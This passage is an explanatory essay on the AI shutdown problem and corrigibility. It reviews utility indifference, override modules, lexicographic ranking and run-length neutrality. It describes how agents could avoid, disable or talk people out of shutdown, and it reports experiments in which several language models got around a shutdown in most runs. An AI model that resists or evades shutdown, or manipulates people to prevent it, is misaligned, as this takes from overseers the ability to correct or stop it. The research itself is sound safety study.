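A designer who programs a robot to treat every veto as correct no longer relies on the robot's model of the human for that one decision. Some researchers want to separate shutdown from learned preferences entirely, so that the robot stops when told to, whatever it believes about the human's reasons.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a robot corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most objectives would give it a reason to resist. It must let them change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken off switch, or at least report it, and it must preserve their control as it builds other machines or rewrites itself. For a robot with a shutdown button, they give five criteria:

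1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about the objective could meet these criteria. For example, a robot that maximised people's inner satisfaction would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. They also rejected penalties for deception, because a robot with a reason to deceive would look for ways to deceive that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

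### A hard-coded override

Carey tries a simpler remedy in the game where the robot's reward formula may contain a sign error. The robot learns and plans as before, but its code forces it to switch off whenever the human orders it to. If the faulty robot chooses the risky action, the human can now stop it and get 0 instead of −50.

Suppose she always recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one. She gets 1 in the 90% of games where the formula is correct and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. Recommending the risky action when it is good and stopping the robot only when it is bad would raise her average to 1.45, but only if she always acts in time. If she stops the faulty robot's harmful choice in time with probability $q$, her average is $1.45 - 2.5(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 42%.

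The benefit disappears if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route on which she has no chance to stop it. The override determines how the robot responds to an order, but the robot still plans with the faulty formula. It knows about the override and counts a shutdown as the loss of something worth 2 or 54. Since it thinks she would give the order only by mistake, its incentive to avoid her is small. If it expects such a mistake once in 250 games, and the action is worth 28 on average, avoiding the override is worth about 0.11 to it. That is enough to make it avoid her if it otherwise loses nothing by the detour, and the game then has a negative value for her again. Any forced response has this weakness when the robot can foresee it and has a reason to avoid it.

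### Paying the robot to be indifferent

A designer could remove the robot's reason to avoid shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. If the reward is too large, the robot switches itself off even when its formula is correct, and in Carey's game the human then gains nothing. Soares and colleagues add that if the robot can't reach its own button, it might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such systems could serve as trip wires for dangerous capabilities, and that designers can overcome the problem of systems manipulating people into shutting them down.

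Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the payment so that the robot gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the robot should want to keep the switch even if it could rewrite itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, $U_N$ is the normal objective and $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down safely. The robot takes an action $a$, and then someone either presses the button or doesn't. Without a press, the robot maximises $U_N$. After a press, it maximises $U_S + f(a)$, where

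$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The first term compensates the robot for the work it would have done, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this robot shuts down after a button press and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

But the robot also won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that ignores shutdown commands would gain 0.01 under $U_N$ if nobody pressed the button and lose 1,000 under $U_S$ if someone did. The robot still chooses that software, because $f$ rises by 1,000.01 and leaves the robot 0.01 better off whether or not the button is pressed.

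Until someone presses the button, the robot also acts as if it were certain that nobody will. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The robot could instead build a small arm that presses its button after tails. Because the robot assumes that nobody will press the button, it concludes that the coin will land heads if it builds the arm, and so it values building the arm at 10. This gives it a reason to have itself shut down whenever there is bad news. Soares and colleagues think a different form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but expect the failure to preserve shutdown to be harder to repair.

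Carey examines a cruder version, in which the robot receives its compensation only once it reaches the point where the human can stop it. The robot won't avoid that point if doing so has a slight disadvantage, but it will if doing so brings a small benefit, for instance because the switch's parts are useful for something else. This happens because the compensation removes the robot's main reason to avoid the switch without giving it a reason to preserve it. A designer could keep the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but then its choices would often be undefined. If the human settled every tie, the robot would have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and it would lose most of its autonomy.

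Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module whose code people can verify separately. The rest of the robot must meet three requirements:

- The module can override the robot's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The robot has a small incentive to keep it.

All three should hold even if the reward formula, the prior or the robot's list of actions is wrong. Carey thought such a design was feasible within an assistance game but didn't build one.

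### Ranking the shutdown instruction above every task

A robot has a reason to keep its off switch if its own highest-priority objective is to obey shutdown instructions. Benavoli and colleagues first consider a bonus for following the human's instruction, whether it is to stop or to stay on. The bonus must depend on the instruction, because a robot that learns from records without the human's instructions will come to prefer whichever outcome was more common, and will try either to stop every time or to stay on every time.

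A fixed bonus also fails when there are many tasks. If the best and worst results of a task differ by 10, a bonus of 11 is enough to make the robot obey in that task. With 100 tasks, disobedience could gain the robot 1,000, which is more than the bonus. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless. Infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot couldn't choose between tasks.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the value of the task only to break ties. They prove that such a robot never blocks a shutdown the human wants or causes one she doesn't want, however many tasks there are.

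The robot must recognise the instruction and know which of its options comply with it. The proof also takes the instruction as given. Obeying "stop" and obeying "stay on" earn the same top score, so if the robot can do more work by staying on, the lower layer gives it a reason to persuade the human not to say "stop".

Ranking obedience strictly above useful work sacrifices little of that work when the robot knows what its actions will do. When it doesn't, even a tiny improvement in the chance of obedience outweighs any amount of useful work. Soares and colleagues warned that a robot that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Benavoli and colleagues see a similar problem with a top-ranked rule against killing, which could forbid a robot to drive. They think shutdown is easier because people can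 prepare for it, as when a qualified pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate scores to reward the robot for, from highest priority to lowest, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. The scores have finite weights, which is possible in a single round because the task score has a maximum. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy always waits for approval if it can, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages. This holds whatever mistakes the human makes, because waiting earns the same points whether she answers well or badly. A sign error in the task score therefore can't lead the robot to bypass her.

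The other four scores still have to be right, and Nayebi expects developers to learn them from data. A robot that confuses shutting down with some other action, as in Carey's counterexample to the trial period, could have a perfect ranking and still not stop. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the scores are slightly wrong. The bound requires the error to be small in every situation, so it does not cover the narrow spikes that Cross and colleagues described.

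Nayebi's theorem for many rounds needs even stronger assumptions. The weight of each safety rule must leave a margin larger than anything the robot could gain in later rounds. The smallest margin is less than the weight of the fourth score, while the later gains include all four safety weights, and the other three are each larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if the robot values a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This excludes agents that plan far ahead, which are the most likely to find a way around a switch.

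Nayebi also proves that a corrigible robot can do harm and an incorrigible one can do good. In a single round, Nayebi's robot is sure to benefit the human on average if she vetoes every proposal that looks worse to her than switching the robot off, and if switching it off is itself harmless on average. The drawback is that someone has to approve everything the robot does.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

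Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that a robot have preferences only between runs of the same length, measured from start to shutdown. If it has to choose between runs of different lengths, it picks at random, however much better one of them is. Developers might be able to train this condition into a robot even if they fail to give it the right values. They could also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, a robot is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids shutdown by satisfying her. The length of a run is much simpler to define than resistance.

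Ordinary indifference isn't enough, because a slight improvement to one option ends it. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that robots with complete preferences will therefore rarely be indifferent about when they shut down. If preferences are incomplete, a lack of preference between two options can survive such improvements, as with the person who couldn't compare two countries. From this and some further conditions, Thornley proves that the robot maximises expected utility while ignoring its effect on the probability of each run length.

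*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question for language models. A model is writing a legal brief that will score 3 if its run is short and 9 if its run is long, and there is a 65% chance that the run will be short. The model can spend effort to reduce that chance to 25%, but the brief will then score only 1 or 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser spends the effort. A neutral model does not, because the brief would score lower at either run length.

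Thornley's argument doesn't depend on the robot having the right objective. A neutral robot that wanted only paperclips still wouldn't give up any to avoid shutdown, so a missing candidate or a sign error wouldn't give it a reason to make that trade. But the robot must correctly identify when a run ends. If it doesn't count a copy of itself on another server as part of the run, it could shut down on time and leave the copy working.

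Cullen and colleagues trained four language models by lowering the reward each time a model repeated a run length within a series of attempts. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so the best policy was to choose a length at random. On a scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 after conventional training. In questions like the one about the legal brief, the share of answers in which a model gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after conventional training. These results are encouraging, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from having a real opportunity to resist shutdown.

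Neutrality can greatly reduce what a robot achieves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the robot presses a button that delays shutdown. The longer game lets it collect more coins, but a neutral robot presses the button only half the time. It would still press only half the time if the longer game offered a million coins, so the possible loss has no limit. Cullen and colleagues report nearly perfect usefulness because they compare each result with the best possible one for the run length the model chose. They acknowledge that the expected score would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness.

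Neutrality doesn't solve Carey's problem of side benefits either. Suppose the robot could use parts of the off switch to do slightly better work at every run length, and every length remained possible. It would take the switch apart, since it ignores how doing so affects how long it will run. It wouldn't give anything up to hide what it had done, so people might notice, but it would have no incentive to keep the switch.

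### Why the robot may still need to understand the order

Defenders of value uncertainty can reply that a robot that obeys without understanding can never improve on the human's judgement and will also obey mistaken orders, such as a toddler's order to stop the car. Even obeying a correct order to stop may require knowing something about what people care about. Soares and colleagues ask what a robot should do if it is told to stop halfway through constructing a building. It could abandon its heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby, or it could spend days taking down what it has built.

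Thorstad thinks learned values may be enough to secure shutdown in an emergency. He compares the robot to a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem, Thorstad argues, describes a robot that nobody has asked to stop. A request changes the robot's situation because it is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the robot cares about people's wishes, it also has a direct reason to comply. Its model of human values can be incomplete, as long as an urgent request counts as a bad sign in that model.

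Carey's faulty robot has no such model, so greater urgency would not change its decision. But a sign error in a small game doesn't show how often real systems will make mistakes this serious, and Thorstad reasonably asks those who expect catastrophe to defend the assumption that such mistakes will occur.

The experiments so far mostly concern unclear or conflicting instructions. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Explicitly instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by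 telling them exactly how to comply.

A ranking rule wouldn't have helped a model that didn't understand what the instruction required. Models also don't reliably learn such a ranking from ordinary training. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is supposed to take priority over the user's message. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in Schlatter's experiment resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

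### Combining fixed rules with learned preferences

Benavoli and colleagues propose a robot that uses learned preferences to decide what to do and when to ask, but follows a fixed rule when ordered to stop. Shutdown instructions form the top layer. In the lower layer, the robot remains uncertain about what the human wants and may defer to her. They assume that she makes mistakes about tasks but gives shutdown instructions correctly.

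This requires much less of the human than approving every action. Rob could book rooms without asking and cancel whenever Alice objected. As long as she noticed the noisy rooms in time, this would protect her just as well as approving each booking in advance. If she objected by mistake, she would lose that booking, but Rob wouldn't learn to distrust her.

The combination is weakest before Alice has said anything. If Rob's model of her is wrong, Rob may expect her objections to be mistakes and book at the last minute, when she has no time to cancel. Thornley's condition doesn't prevent this, because cancelling a booking doesn't end Rob's run. A high-priority score for keeping the human able to intervene, like Nayebi's, could discourage last-minute booking, but only if Rob recognised it as interference.

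A fixed shutdown rule also lets people repair the hypothesis space, even if the robot would reject new candidate objectives while running. If it shuts down on request, people can replace the candidates while it is off, provided that no copy or successor is still running with the old ones.
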